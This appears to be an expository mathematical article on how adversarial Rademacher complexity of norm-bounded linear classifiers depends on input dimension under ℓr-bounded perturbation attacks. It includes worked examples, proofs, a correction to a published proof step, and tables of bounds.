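# Dimension dependence of adversarial Rademacher complexity for linear classifiers

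## Linear classifiers, bounded attacks and Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity measures how closely the functions in a class can match a random pattern of plus and minus signs. A class that can match any pattern can also fit the noise in a training sample. If the complexity is low, a classifier that does well on its training data will do about as well on new data. Adversarial Rademacher complexity is the same measure when an attacker may alter each input slightly before it reaches the classifier. For linear classifiers, an attack can make the complexity grow with the number of input coordinates (the dimension), at a rate that depends on the limits on the weights and on the attacker's alterations.

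Interest in this quantity comes from image recognition. Changes too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify a picture with high confidence. The usual defence, adversarial training, fits the network to attacked pictures instead of clean ones. The trained network is much more accurate on attacked training pictures than on new attacked ones. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites a network that reached about 96% accuracy on attacked training images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, but only 47% on attacked test images. Later methods narrowed the gap to roughly 80% against 60%, according to *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2026). Linear classifiers are far simpler than these networks, and the best attack on them has an exact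 formula.

### Margins and norms

A linear classifier takes an input x with d coordinates, such as the brightness of each of the 784 pixels in a 28 × 28 image. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds the products to get the output w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. The prediction is the sign of the output, +1 for one class and −1 for the other. If the correct label is y, the margin is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is right. For example, if w = (3, −4), x = (2, 1) and y = +1, the output is 6 − 4 = 2, so the margin is 2.

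A norm measures the size of a vector. The ℓp norm, written ‖w‖p, is the p-th root of the sum of the entries' absolute values raised to the power p, and ‖w‖∞ is the largest absolute entry. For w = (3, −4), the ℓ1 norm is 7, the ℓ2 norm is 5 and the ℓ∞ norm is 4. The choice of norm makes little difference with two coordinates but a large difference with many. For example, a vector of 784 entries, each equal to 1/28, has ℓ2 norm 1 and ℓ1 norm 28.

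Every exponent r has a dual exponent r* satisfying 1/r + 1/r* = 1. So 1 pairs with ∞, 2 pairs with itself, and 4 pairs with 4/3. The dual norm ‖w‖r* is the largest value that w·s can take when ‖s‖r is at most 1. This is easy to check for w = (3, −4):

- If each entry of s may be as large as 1 in absolute value (r = ∞), the best s is (1, −1), and w·s = 7 = ‖w‖₁.
- If the ℓ2 norm of s may be at most 1, the best s is (0.6, −0.8), and w·s = 5 = ‖w‖₂.
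- If the absolute entries of s may sum to at most 1 (r = 1), the best s puts everything on the larger weight. It is (0, −1), and w·s = 4 = ‖w‖∞.

### The worst-case margin

The attacker knows the weights and may replace x with any x' whose ℓr distance from x is at most ε. The attack happens after training, so the classifier cannot adapt.

Start with r = ∞, where every coordinate can move by up to ε regardless of what the others do. The attacked margin is a sum of terms y wⱼ x'ⱼ, one per coordinate, so the attacker can minimize each term separately. Where y wⱼ is positive, the attacker lowers the coordinate by ε, and where it is negative, the attacker raises it by ε. Either way the margin drops by ε|wⱼ|. The drops add up to ε‖w‖₁, and the smallest margin the attacker can force is

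y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁.

In the example above with ε = 0.1, the attacker moves x from (2, 1) to (1.9, 1.1). The margin becomes 5.7 − 4.4 = 1.3, which is 2 − 0.1 × 7. At ε = 0.3 the margin is −0.1, so the classifier is wrong.

For other values of r the coordinates share a budget and the attacker can no longer treat them one at a time, but the dual norm does the work. Write x' = x + εs with ‖s‖r ≤ 1. The attack changes the margin by εy(w·s), and the most negative value of this is −ε‖w‖r*. The worst-case margin is therefore

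y(w·x) − ε‖w‖r*,

a formula that Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, prove for every r ≥ 1. With ε = 0.1 the example's margin falls to 1.5 under an ℓ2 attack and to 1.6 under an ℓ1 attack.

The subtracted amount depends on the weights but not on x or y, so every example in the sample loses the same amount of margin. This amount can be large. For the vector of 784 equal entries and ε = 0.1, an ℓ2 attack removes 0.1 from the margin and an ℓ∞ attack removes 2.8.

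### Rademacher complexity by hand

Fix a sample of n inputs x₁, …, xₙ and a class F of functions. Toss a fair coin for each input to get a sign σᵢ, either +1 or −1. Then find the function in F whose outputs agree best with the signs, in the sense of making the average of σᵢf(xᵢ) as large as possible. The empirical Rademacher complexity is the mean of that best value over all the coin tosses:

R_S(F) = E_σ [ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

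The subscript S stands for the sample, and "sup" (supremum) means the largest value, or the limit of values if no function attains it.

For example, let the class contain every linear function with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, and let the inputs be (1, 0) and (0, 1). If both signs are +1, the weights that maximize (w₁ + w₂)/2 are (0.707, 0.707), and the maximum is 0.707. If the signs are +1 and −1, the best weights are (0.707, −0.707), and the maximum is again 0.707. The other two sign patterns give the same value by symmetry, so the Rademacher complexity, which is the average over all four patterns, is 0.707.

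Now let both inputs be (1, 0). When the signs agree, which happens half the time, w = (1, 0) achieves the value 1. When they disagree, the two terms cancel for every w and the value is 0. The complexity is the average, 0.5. It is lower because no function can give different outputs on identical inputs, so no function can match the half of the sign patterns in which the signs differ.

The class of margins yᵢ(w·xᵢ) has the same Rademacher complexity as the class of outputs w·xᵢ, because multiplying a fair random sign by a fixed label yᵢ = ±1 gives another fair random sign.

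### From complexity to error on new data

A loss function turns a prediction into a penalty. The generalization gap of a classifier is its average loss on the whole distribution minus its average loss on the training sample, and the robust generalization gap is the same difference when both losses are under attack. Let H be the class of loss functions that arises as the classifier ranges over F, and suppose that losses lie between 0 and C. The standard theorem, which Xiao and colleagues credit to Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), is that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every classifier in the class satisfies

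generalization gap ≤ 2R_S(H) + 3C √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

(The version in Yin and colleagues multiplies the complexity by an unnecessary factor of C, which makes no difference when C = 1.) The last term does not depend on the class. For C = 1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.13 with 1,000 examples and 0.013 with 100,000.

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer prove the bound for losses between 0 and 1 in their textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026). Changing one training example moves the largest gap over all classifiers in the class by at most 1/n, so this gap is rarely far from its mean. To bound the mean, they replace the average over the distribution with the average over a second, imaginary sample of the same size. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples flips the sign of the difference between their losses, so random swaps can be written as random signs σᵢ. These swaps don't change the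 mean because the samples are interchangeable. The expression then splits into two copies of the Rademacher complexity, which gives the factor 2. The resulting bound uses the complexity averaged over samples, and replacing it with the complexity of the observed sample raises the constant in the last term to 3.

The theorem is a uniform convergence result, so it covers every classifier in the class at once, including the one with the largest gap. The classifier that training selects may have a much smaller gap, which matters later for bounded losses.

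There is still a step missing, because the theorem needs the complexity of the losses and the formulas above concern margins. Suppose the loss is φ(margin), where φ is L-Lipschitz, meaning that a change of t in the margin changes the loss by at most L|t|. Talagrand's contraction lemma then gives

R_S(H) ≤ L · R_S(F).

For a single example, the proof averages over σ₁ = ±1, which shows that the complexity of the losses is half the largest difference between the losses of two functions in the class. That is at most L times half the largest difference between their margins, which is L times the complexity of the margins. Bandeira and colleagues extend the proof to n examples by removing φ from one example at a time.

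A common choice of φ is the ramp loss, which is 1 for margins below 0, falls linearly to 0 at margin ρ, and stays at 0 beyond. Its slope is never steeper than 1/ρ, and it is never smaller than the 0-or-1 loss that counts mistakes. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class has an error rate of at most

average ramp loss on the sample + (2/ρ) R_S(F) + 3 √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

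Both steps still work under attack. If φ never increases as the margin grows, the attacker maximizes the loss by minimizing the margin, so the attacked loss is φ of the worst-case margin. The same bound then holds for the error rate under attack, with the ramp loss and the complexity both computed from worst-case margins. Some papers, including Xiao and colleagues' paper, reserve the name "adversarial Rademacher complexity" for the complexity of the class of attacked losses. Here it means the complexity of the worst-case margins, which contraction relates to that of the attacked losses.

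### Linear classes with no attacker

Let F contain all linear functions with ‖w‖p ≤ W, and let q be the dual exponent of p. For fixed signs, the sum Σσᵢ(w·xᵢ) equals w·(Σσᵢxᵢ). By the definition of the dual norm, its largest value over the class is W‖Σσᵢxᵢ‖q. Hence

R_S(F) = (W/n) E‖Σσᵢxᵢ‖q.

This formula is exact and, as Yin and colleagues point out, contains no explicit d. The dimension can still affect its value through the data, since an input with every coordinate equal to ±1 has ℓ2 norm √d. But if the inputs' ℓ2 norms stay the same as coordinates are added, the formula adds no further dependence on d when p = 2.

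For p = 2, q is also 2. The mean of a norm is at most the square root of the mean of its square, and when the square is multiplied out the cross terms σᵢσⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ) average to zero. Only the sum of the ‖xᵢ‖₂² remains. If every input has ℓ2 norm at most B, this gives

R_S(F) ≤ WB/√n.

For the two perpendicular inputs above, the bound equals the exact value, 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. For the two identical inputs, the bound is also 0.707, but the exact value is 0.5. With W = B = 1, n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.5, the complexity term in the margin bound is at most 0.126.

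For p = 1 the dual exponent is ∞, and the norm picks out the coordinate whose signed sum is largest in absolute value. A single such sum is typically of order √n, but the largest of d of them is somewhat bigger. Massart's lemma, a bound on the expected maximum of finitely many random sums, puts a price on taking that maximum. If no entry of any input exceeds M in absolute value,

R_S(F) ≤ WM √( 2 ln(2d) / n ).

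This bound depends on the dimension d only through the square root of a logarithm. With W = M = 1 and n = 1,000, it is 0.121 for d = 784 and 0.169 for d = 784,000.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) show in *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets*, a companion note to their paper on attacks, that a better proof could not remove the logarithm. Suppose three inputs have eight coordinates each, and each coordinate's values across the three inputs form a different one of the eight patterns of three signs. Whatever signs the coin tosses produce, one coordinate matches them exactly, and putting the whole weight W on that coordinate gives the value W. The same construction works for any n with d = 2ⁿ, so the complexity stays at W however large the sample, whereas a bound without the logarithm would fall as 1/√n. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri concede that 2ⁿ coordinates is unrealistic for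 most applications.

Their note also gives bounds for every other p. The bounds use W/n times the ℓq norm of a d-dimensional vector, where each entry is the ℓ2 norm of one coordinate's values across the sample. The complexity is at least 1/√2 times this quantity for every p, and at most the quantity itself for p ≥ 2. For p between 1 and 2, the upper bound is the quantity times a factor of about √(q/e), which grows without limit as p approaches 1.

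All of this is for clean inputs. Under attack, each margin gives way to its worst case and the complexity becomes

(1/n) E_σ [ sup over ‖w‖p ≤ W of Σ σᵢ ( yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖r* ) ].

Khim and Loh introduced adversarial Rademacher complexity in 2018, at the same time as Yin and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. Yin and colleagues found upper and lower bounds for ℓ∞ attacks that match up to a constant, and Awasthi and colleagues extended them to every ℓr attack at the same conference in 2020. Both groups studied how much the extra term ε‖w‖r* adds to the complexity, and whether this addition grows with the dimension d even when the inputs do not.

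## Weights bounded in an ℓp norm, with every input coordinate attacked

If the attacker can move every coordinate by up to ε, the added term does grow with the dimension, even when the inputs stay the same size. Yin and colleagues proved this for every p above 1. Write R for the standard Rademacher complexity of the linear functions with ‖w‖p ≤ W, and R_adv for the adversarial complexity of the same class on the same sample. Their theorem is

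max{ R, cεW d^(1/q)/√n } ≤ R_adv ≤ R + εW d^(1/q)/√n.

Here q is the dual exponent of p, and c is a constant between 0 and 1 that is the same for every sample, dimension and norm. Since 1/q = 1 − 1/p, the dimension factor d^(1/q) is d^(1/4) for p = 4/3, √d for p = 2 and d for p = ∞. For p = 1 the factor is 1, so it does not grow with d.

The larger of two positive numbers is at least half their sum, so the left side is at least c/2 times the right side. The two sides therefore match up to a constant, and no proof could replace d^(1/q) with a smaller power of d. Khim and Loh gave a similar upper bound but, as Yin and colleagues point out, no lower bound.

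The theorem also implies that an attack never reduces the complexity, even though it lowers every margin. The lower margins can correlate with random signs just as well.

### How lowering every margin adds complexity

The attack subtracts the same amount, ε‖w‖₁, from every margin, so choosing w also sets a constant offset. A constant can agree slightly with random signs. Suppose 1,000 coin tosses give 480 plus signs and 520 minus signs. The constant −1 then has an average agreement of (520 − 480)/1,000 = 0.04 with the signs. If the plus signs outnumber the minus signs, the constant 0 has higher agreement than any negative constant.

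Let v = (1/n)Σσᵢ be the average of the random signs. Over all constants c between −K and 0, the maximum of cv is K|v| when v is negative and 0 when v is positive. These two cases are equally likely, so the Rademacher complexity of this class of constants is ½K·E|v|.

For the attacked linear class, K is the largest value of ε‖w‖₁. The norm ‖w‖₁ equals w·s, where s is a vector of ±1s whose signs match those of w. The ℓq norm of s is d^(1/q), so w·s is at most W d^(1/q) by the definition of the dual norm. A weight vector with all d entries equal to W/d^(1/p) reaches this bound, so K = εW d^(1/q). For p = 2, W = 1 and d = 784, this is the earlier vector with every entry equal to 1/28.

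So K = εW d^(1/q), and the constants have complexity

T = ½ εW d^(1/q) E|v|.

In terms of T, the theorem has a sharper form:

max{ R, T } ≤ R_adv ≤ R + T.

The adversarial complexity is at least the larger of two ordinary complexities, one for the linear functions and one for the constants, and at most their sum. These bounds differ by at most a factor of 2.

### The proof

Let u = (1/n)Σσᵢyᵢxᵢ, the average of the inputs after multiplying each by its label and its random sign. The average of σᵢ times the worst-case margin is then w·u − εv‖w‖₁, so

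(1) R_adv = E sup [ w·u − εv‖w‖₁ ],

where the supremum is over all w with ‖w‖p ≤ W. Without an attack, the same expression is R = E sup w·u.

For the upper bound, allow a different w for each of the two terms. This extra freedom can only raise the supremum, so

R_adv ≤ E sup w·u + E sup ( −εv‖w‖₁ ).

The first term on the right is R. The second is largest at w = 0 when v is positive and at a weight vector with the largest ℓ1 norm when v is negative, so its mean is T.

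Awasthi and colleagues prove the lower bounds with two symmetries. Flipping all the random signs at once doesn't change their distribution, but it turns u into −u and v into −v. Hence

(2) R_adv = E sup [ −w·u + εv‖w‖₁ ].

The class also contains −w whenever it contains w, and the two have the same ℓ1 norm. Replacing w with −w in (2) gives

(3) R_adv = E sup [ w·u + εv‖w‖₁ ].

Now take the average of (1) and (3). The sum of two suprema is at least the supremum of the sum, and in the sum the terms with v cancel:

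R_adv ≥ ½ E sup [ 2w·u ] = R.

In the average of (2) and (3), the terms with u cancel instead:

R_adv ≥ ½ E sup [ 2εv‖w‖₁ ] = T.

The only remaining step is to bound E|v|. The cross terms in v² average to zero, as before, so v² has mean 1/n and E|v| is at most 1/√n. Awasthi and colleagues use Khintchine's inequality, a general bound on sums with random signs, to show that E|v| is at least 1/√(2n).

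Khintchine's lower bound, √n·E|v| ≥ 1/√2, can also be checked directly for plain coin tosses. When n is even, E|v| equals the probability of an exact tie between plus and minus signs. Going from n to n + 2 tosses multiplies that probability by (n + 1)/(n + 2) and √n by √((n + 2)/n), so it multiplies √n·E|v| by (n + 1)/√(n(n + 2)), which is slightly more than 1. Over even n, √n·E|v| therefore rises from 0.707 at n = 2 towards √(2/π) ≈ 0.798. When n is odd, one more toss leaves the mean of |Σσᵢ| unchanged, so √n·E|v| is larger for n tosses than for n + 1. The smallest value is therefore 1/√2, at n = 2.

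With these limits on E|v|, the added term satisfies

εW d^(1/q) / (2√(2n)) ≤ T ≤ εW d^(1/q) / (2√n).

The constant c in the theorem can therefore be 1/(2√2) ≈ 0.354, and the constant in the upper bound falls from 1 to ½. The saving comes from leaving out the tosses in which v is positive. The original proof counts them, although the attack term can't help the class match the signs in those tosses.

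Simple samples show that neither side of the sharper theorem can improve in general:

- If every input is the zero vector, R is 0 and R_adv equals T.
- If every input is its label times (1, …, 1) and ε is below 1, then u = v(1, …, 1). The best value is W d^(1/q)|v|(1 − ε) when v is positive and W d^(1/q)|v|(1 + ε) when it is negative. The attack's effects cancel in the mean, and R_adv equals R exactly.
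- If every input is its label times (1, 0, …, 0) and p = ∞, each weight can be chosen separately. The first coordinate contributes R, the others together contribute T(1 − 1/d), and R_adv is very close to R + T when d is large.

So the added term in the bound can be large even when the attack does not raise the complexity, as in the sample of identical signed inputs.

### A slip in the original proof

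The proof that Yin and colleagues give is different, and one step in it is wrong. They try to solve for the best w. For fixed u and v, they observe that each weight of the best w should have the same sign as the corresponding entry of u, and they replace ‖w‖₁ with w·sgn(u), where sgn(u) is the vector of signs of u. The expression to maximize becomes w·(u − εv sgn(u)), and by the dual norm they get

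sup [ w·u − εv‖w‖₁ ] = W ‖u − εv sgn(u)‖q.

This is equation (10) of the appendix in the longer version of their paper, rewritten in the present notation. (They leave out the factor 1/n in u and v and include ε in v.)

The trouble is that w·sgn(u) equals ‖w‖₁ only if w and u have matching signs, whereas the last step maximizes over every w. When εv is larger than |uⱼ|, the j-th entry of u − εv sgn(u) has the opposite sign to uⱼ. The formula then picks a weight of the wrong sign and treats the attack's penalty on that weight as a gain. In fact the best choice is to set the weight to zero. A weight of size |wⱼ| contributes at most |wⱼ|(|uⱼ| − εv), and this is negative. The correct value is

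sup [ w·u − εv‖w‖₁ ] = W ‖(|u| − εv)₊‖q,

where |u| − εv has entries |uⱼ| − εv, and the subscript + means that zero replaces any negative entry.

One example with one coordinate is enough to show the difference. Let W = 1, x = 0.05, y = +1 and ε = 0.1.

- If σ = +1, then u = 0.05 and v = 1. The expression to maximize is 0.05w − 0.1|w|, and the best value is 0, at w = 0. Equation (10) gives 0.05.
- If σ = −1, the expression is −0.05w + 0.1|w|, and the best value is 0.15, at w = −1. Equation (10) gives 0.15 as well.

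The true adversarial complexity is the mean, 0.075, while equation (10) leads to 0.10.

The theorem's upper bound still holds, since an upper bound on an overstated quantity is also an upper bound on the true one. From equation (10), Yin and colleagues also derive the lower bound R_adv ≥ εW d^(1/q) E|v| = 2T. This inequality is false in the example, where 2T is 0.10 and the true R_adv is 0.075. The theorem is still correct as stated, because it only needs some constant c, and the sign-flip proof gives one without solving for the best w.

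The paper in the 2019 conference proceedings has the same theorem, and Yin and colleagues leave its proof to a separate supplement.

### Numbers for p = 2

If W = 1, n = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and the inputs have ℓ2 norm 1, the standard complexity is at most 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.032 in any dimension. The added term is at most ½ × 0.1 × √d/√1,000. The dimensions below correspond to square images with 14, 28 and 56 pixels on a side.

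| Dimension d | Standard complexity, at most | Added term, at most | Adversarial complexity with one informative coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 | 0.032 | 0.022 | 0.034 |
| 784 | 0.032 | 0.044 | 0.049 |
| 3,136 | 0.032 | 0.089 | 0.083 |

The bound on the added term doubles each time the dimension quadruples, and it overtakes the bound on the standard complexity at d = 400. The margin bound with ρ = 0.5 multiplies complexities by four, so the attack adds at most 0.089, 0.177 and 0.354 to the bound on the error rate, compared with 0.126 from the standard complexity.

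The number of examples needed to keep T constant as d increases grows like d^(2/q), which is proportional to d for p = 2 and to d² for p = ∞. For p = 2 and the same W and ε, keeping T below 0.01 takes 4,900 examples at d = 196, 19,600 at d = 784 and 78,400 at d = 3,136.

The last column of the table gives exact values for one sample, in which every input is its label times (1, 0, …, 0). Here u = v(1, 0, …, 0), and the corrected formula gives

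R_adv = ½ E|v| · [ (1 − ε) + √(1 + 2ε + dε²) ].

For 1,000 tosses, E|v| is 0.0252, which is also the standard complexity of this sample. At d = 3,136 the attack more than triples the complexity. At d = 784 the true complexity under attack is 0.049, but Equation (10) leads to 0.075 if sgn(0) counts as 1 and 0.025 if it counts as 0.

This sample is easy to classify. With w = (1, 0, …, 0), every margin is 1 before the attack and 0.9 after it. The extra complexity comes from weight vectors with nonzero entries in many of the empty coordinates. If d = 3,136 and every weight is 1/56, each margin is about 0.018 before the attack, and the attack subtracts 5.6. Nobody would choose this classifier, but it counts towards the complexity because the class includes every w with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1.

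### When the inputs grow with the dimension

These numbers keep the ℓ2 norm of the inputs at 1 as the dimension rises. The attack does not stay the same size. Moving every coordinate by 0.1 produces a perturbation with ℓ2 norm 0.1√d, which is 1.4 at d = 196, 2.8 at d = 784 and 5.6 at d = 3,136. For p = 2 and inputs of ℓ2 norm at most B, the upper bound in the theorem is

R_adv ≤ (W/√n) · ( B + ½ε√d ),

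where ε√d is the ℓ2 norm of the largest perturbation. The dimension factor measures how strong the attack is in the norm that suits the weights. If ε shrank in proportion to 1/√d, the added term would not grow.

In many applications, the inputs' ℓ2 norm grows with the dimension d. For example, a photograph taken at a higher resolution has more pixels, but each pixel is about as bright as before, so the entries stay of order 1 and the norm grows like √d. The standard complexity then grows with d as fast as the added term does.

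To see this for any p, suppose that every entry of every input has absolute value at least a. The standard complexity is W times the mean of ‖u‖q. The mean of a norm is at least the norm of the vector of mean absolute entries, and each entry of u has a mean absolute value of at least a·E|v|. Hence

R ≥ aW d^(1/q) E|v|.

This is T with a in place of ε/2. Since R_adv lies between R and R + T,

R ≤ R_adv ≤ ( 1 + ε/(2a) ) R.

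The dimension cancels, so if every entry is +1 or −1 and ε = 0.1, the attack raises the complexity by at most 5%, whether there are 196 coordinates or 3,136. For p = 2 and n = 1,000, the bound on the standard complexity is now 0.44 at d = 196, 0.89 at d = 784 and 1.77 at d = 3,136. The bounds on the added term are the same as in the table and are small by comparison.

Yin and colleagues call the dimension dependence "unavoidable" when p is above 1. This is true of R_adv, because the lower bound T holds for every sample. But the attack may not cause the dependence, since R may already have it. They allow for this when discussing the theorem, noting that R_adv can be of a larger order than R "depending on the distribution of the data".

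The attack worsens the dependence on dimension when the standard complexity grows more slowly than d^(1/q). The clearest case is adding coordinates that are zero in every input. Suppose each 28 × 28 image gets a black border that makes it 56 × 56. The border only adds extra zero entries to the vector Σσᵢxᵢ, so R stays the same for every p. But the attacker can now alter 3,136 pixels instead of 784, which doubles the added term for p = 2.

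Inputs that shrink evenly are a less convincing case. If all entries have the same absolute value a and the ℓ2 norm is 1, then a = 1/√d, and ε/(2a) is ½ε√d. With ε = 0.1 this is 0.7, 1.4 and 2.8 at the three dimensions in the table, so the factor does appear. But a is then 0.071, 0.036 and 0.018, always less than ε. An attacker who can move each coordinate by more than its own size can reverse the sign of every one. No linear classifier survives this, because

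y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁ ≤ ‖w‖₁ ( ‖x‖∞ − ε ),

and the right side is negative for every nonzero w when ε exceeds the largest entry of x. If ε is below a, on the other hand, the attack raises the complexity by less than half, in any dimension. So with evenly spread inputs, the attack can multiply the complexity by a large factor only when no linear classifier could withstand it anyway. For the factor to be large in a problem that a linear classifier can solve under attack, the inputs have to be uneven, with some entries larger than ε and many that are much smaller.

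For other values of p, the standard complexity depends on the ℓq norm of the inputs, so it can change with d even when their ℓ2 norm is fixed. If the ℓ2 norm is 1 and the entries have equal magnitude, the ℓq norm is d^(1/q − 1/2). For p = ∞, where q = 1, the standard complexity grows like √d and the added term grows like d. For p = 4/3, where q = 4, the standard complexity falls like d^(−1/4) and the added term grows like d^(1/4). In both cases, the ratio of the added term to the standard complexity grows like √d.

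## Attacks measured in other norms

A limit on the attacker can also take the form of a cap on the size of the whole perturbation, measured in an ℓr norm. Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, gave an upper bound that covers every such attack. They also derived the worst-case margin y(w·x) − ε‖w‖r*, before Awasthi and colleagues did. Their bound assumes two limits on the weights, ‖w‖₂ ≤ W and ‖w‖r* ≤ M. If the inputs have ℓ2 norm at most B, then

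R_adv ≤ WB/√n + εM/(2√n).

The first term is the usual bound on the standard complexity for p = 2, and the attack adds the second. The dimension d does not appear explicitly, but M can depend on it. For an ℓ∞ attack, M is √d if ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 is the only limit on the weights. Khim and Loh remark that an attack essentially adds a term of order 1/√n to the complexity, which is true in any fixed dimension but omits the growth with d. They do not give a lower bound, so their result leaves open whether the factor M is necessary.

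Their statement allows an intercept, a constant b added to w·x, but the bound has no term for it. If b can take any value between −β and β, the class contains constant functions when w = 0, and these add βE|v| to the complexity, where v is again the average of the random signs. The bound is correct when the intercept is fixed, for example at 0.

Khim and Loh also work out how the attack affects the training hinge loss, which is 1 minus the margin when the margin is below 1 and zero otherwise. The attack raises the average hinge loss by at most ε‖w‖r* times the fraction of training examples whose worst-case margin is below 1, because the other examples have zero loss with or without the attack. However, the added term εM/(2√n) stays in the bound even if every training example keeps a large margin.

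### The dimension factor for every pair of norms

Awasthi and colleagues replaced M with an explicit function of the dimension and proved a matching lower bound. For weights with ‖w‖p ≤ W and an ℓr attack of radius ε, the dimension factor is

D = max( 1, d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p) ),

and their theorem is

max{ R, εWD/(2√(2n)) } ≤ R_adv ≤ R + εWD/(2√n).

For r = ∞, D equals d^(1/q), which gives the result for attacks on every coordinate. (The versions in their appendix leave out the maximum with 1. Without it, the upper bound can fail when the exponent is negative.)

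The proof uses the same sign-flip argument, with ‖w‖r* in place of ‖w‖₁. The only new step is to show, in two cases, that D is the largest ℓr* norm of any weight vector with ℓp norm at most 1.

- Suppose p ≤ r*. Every entry of w has absolute value at most 1, so |wⱼ|^r* ≤ |wⱼ|^p. The sum of the left sides is therefore at most 1, and so is ‖w‖r*. A vector with a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere attains this value. (If r* = ∞, the norm is the largest absolute entry, which is also at most 1.)
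- Suppose p > r*. Hölder's inequality, which bounds a sum of products by a product of norms, gives Σ|wⱼ|^r* ≤ (Σ|wⱼ|^p)^(r*/p) · d^(1 − r*/p). The first factor on the right is at most 1. Taking the r*-th root leaves ‖w‖r* ≤ d^(1/r* − 1/p), and this exponent equals 1 − 1/r − 1/p. A vector with every entry equal to d^(−1/p) attains the bound.

The classifier that loses the most margin can be one that relies on a single coordinate when p is small, but it is one that spreads its weight evenly over all coordinates when p is large.

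The table gives D for d = 784.

| Attack norm | p = 1 | p = 1.5 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 28 |
| ℓ4 | 1 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 148 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 9.2 | 28 | 784 |

With W = 1, ε = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the added term is at most 0.0016 times the entry in the table. For p = 2, this bound is 0.0016 under an ℓ2 attack, 0.008 under an ℓ4 attack and 0.044 under an ℓ∞ attack.

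The factor is 1 exactly when p ≤ r*. This allows only p = 1 against an ℓ∞ attack, p up to 4/3 against an ℓ4 attack, p up to 2 against an ℓ2 attack, and any p against an ℓ1 attack. Awasthi and colleagues recommend choosing p from this range and write that any other choice "will necessarily incur a dimension-dependent penalty".

In a fixed dimension, though, D grows gradually as p rises above r*. It stays below e ≈ 2.72 as long as 1/p is larger than 1/r* − 1/ln d. For an ℓ∞ attack at d = 784, this holds for p up to about 1.18. Choosing p below r* doesn't make the added term smaller than it is at p = r*, because D is never less than 1. For a given W, the class of weights grows with p, so p = r* gives the largest class without a dimension factor.

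### Equal radii are not equal attacks

The rows of the table use the same ε for attacks of very different strength. Moving each of 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a perturbation with ℓ1 norm 78.4, ℓ2 norm 2.8 and ℓ4 norm 0.53. An ℓ2 attack with radius 0.1 that changes every pixel equally moves each one by less than 0.004.

An ℓ2 attack needs a radius of ε√d, which is 2.8 here, to include every perturbation the ℓ∞ attack allows. For p = 2, the two attacks then have the same added term, because 0.1 × 28 = 2.8 × 1. An ℓ4 attack with radius 0.53 has the same added term too, since 0.53 × 5.3 is also 2.8. An ℓ1 attack would need a radius of 78.4, and its added term would be 28 times as large as the others. So the added term for ℓ2 attacks is independent of dimension only if the ℓ2 radius stays fixed as pixels are added.

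D is also the largest ℓq norm of any perturbation with ℓr norm at most 1, where q is the dual exponent of p. This quantity and the largest ℓr* norm in the lemma both equal the maximum of w·s over all w with ‖w‖p ≤ 1 and all s with ‖s‖r ≤ 1. Swapping p and r therefore leaves D unchanged, which is why 28 appears twice in the table.

*Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the factor in this second sense for deep networks. If clean inputs have ℓ2 norm at most B, attacked inputs have ℓ2 norm at most B + ε·max(1, d^(1/2 − 1/r)). The paper's bound for attacked networks is the standard bound with B replaced by this larger value. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) removes the factor by changing the radius. It studies a limit in which the dimension and the number of examples grow together, and its derivation has ε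 scale like d^(1/2 − 1/r*), which equals 1/D when p = 2 and r ≥ 2.

A stronger attack can have a lower adversarial complexity. In the earlier sample, every input is its label times (1, 0, …, 0). With p = 2, W = 1, n = 1,000 and d = 784, the ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.1 gives a complexity of 0.049. An ℓ2 attack of radius ε₂ ≥ 1 gives ½E|v|(1 + ε₂), which is 0.048 at ε₂ = 2.8. At that radius, the ℓ2 attack allows every perturbation that the ℓ∞ attack allows, as well as others.

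The difference comes from draws of the random signs with more pluses than minuses. A classifier can match those signs only if its worst-case margin is positive. Under the ℓ∞ attack, w = (1, 0, …, 0) has a worst-case margin of 0.9, but no classifier has a positive worst-case margin under the ℓ2 attack. Adversarial complexity is therefore a poor measure of how much damage an attack does.

### Any symmetric set of weights

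The sign-flip proof needs only two facts about the set of weights. It contains −w whenever it contains w, and it contains 0. The argument therefore works for any bounded set K with these properties, and for an attack measured in any norm. Let N be the largest dual norm of any weight vector in K. Then

max{ R, T } ≤ R_adv ≤ R + T, where T = ½ εN·E|v|.

This provides the lower bound that Khim and Loh's result lacks. For example, suppose the weights must satisfy both ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 and ‖w‖₁ ≤ 5. A vector with 25 entries of 1/5 meets both limits, so N = 5 for an ℓ∞ attack. With ε = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the added term is at most 0.008 in any dimension of 25 or more. With the ℓ2 limit alone, it could reach 0.044 at d = 784. The set K does not have to be convex, so the result also covers sets of sparse vectors.

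The general version also shows a limit to the rule p ≤ r*. If K contains a particular vector w, then T is at least ½ε‖w‖r*·E|v|, whichever norm defines K. For example, an ℓ1-bounded class contains the earlier vector, whose 784 entries all equal 1/28, only if W is at least 28. Under an ℓ∞ attack, T is then at least as large as it was for p = 2 and W = 1. Switching to p = 1 avoids the dimension factor only if some classifier with a small ℓ1 norm performs well.

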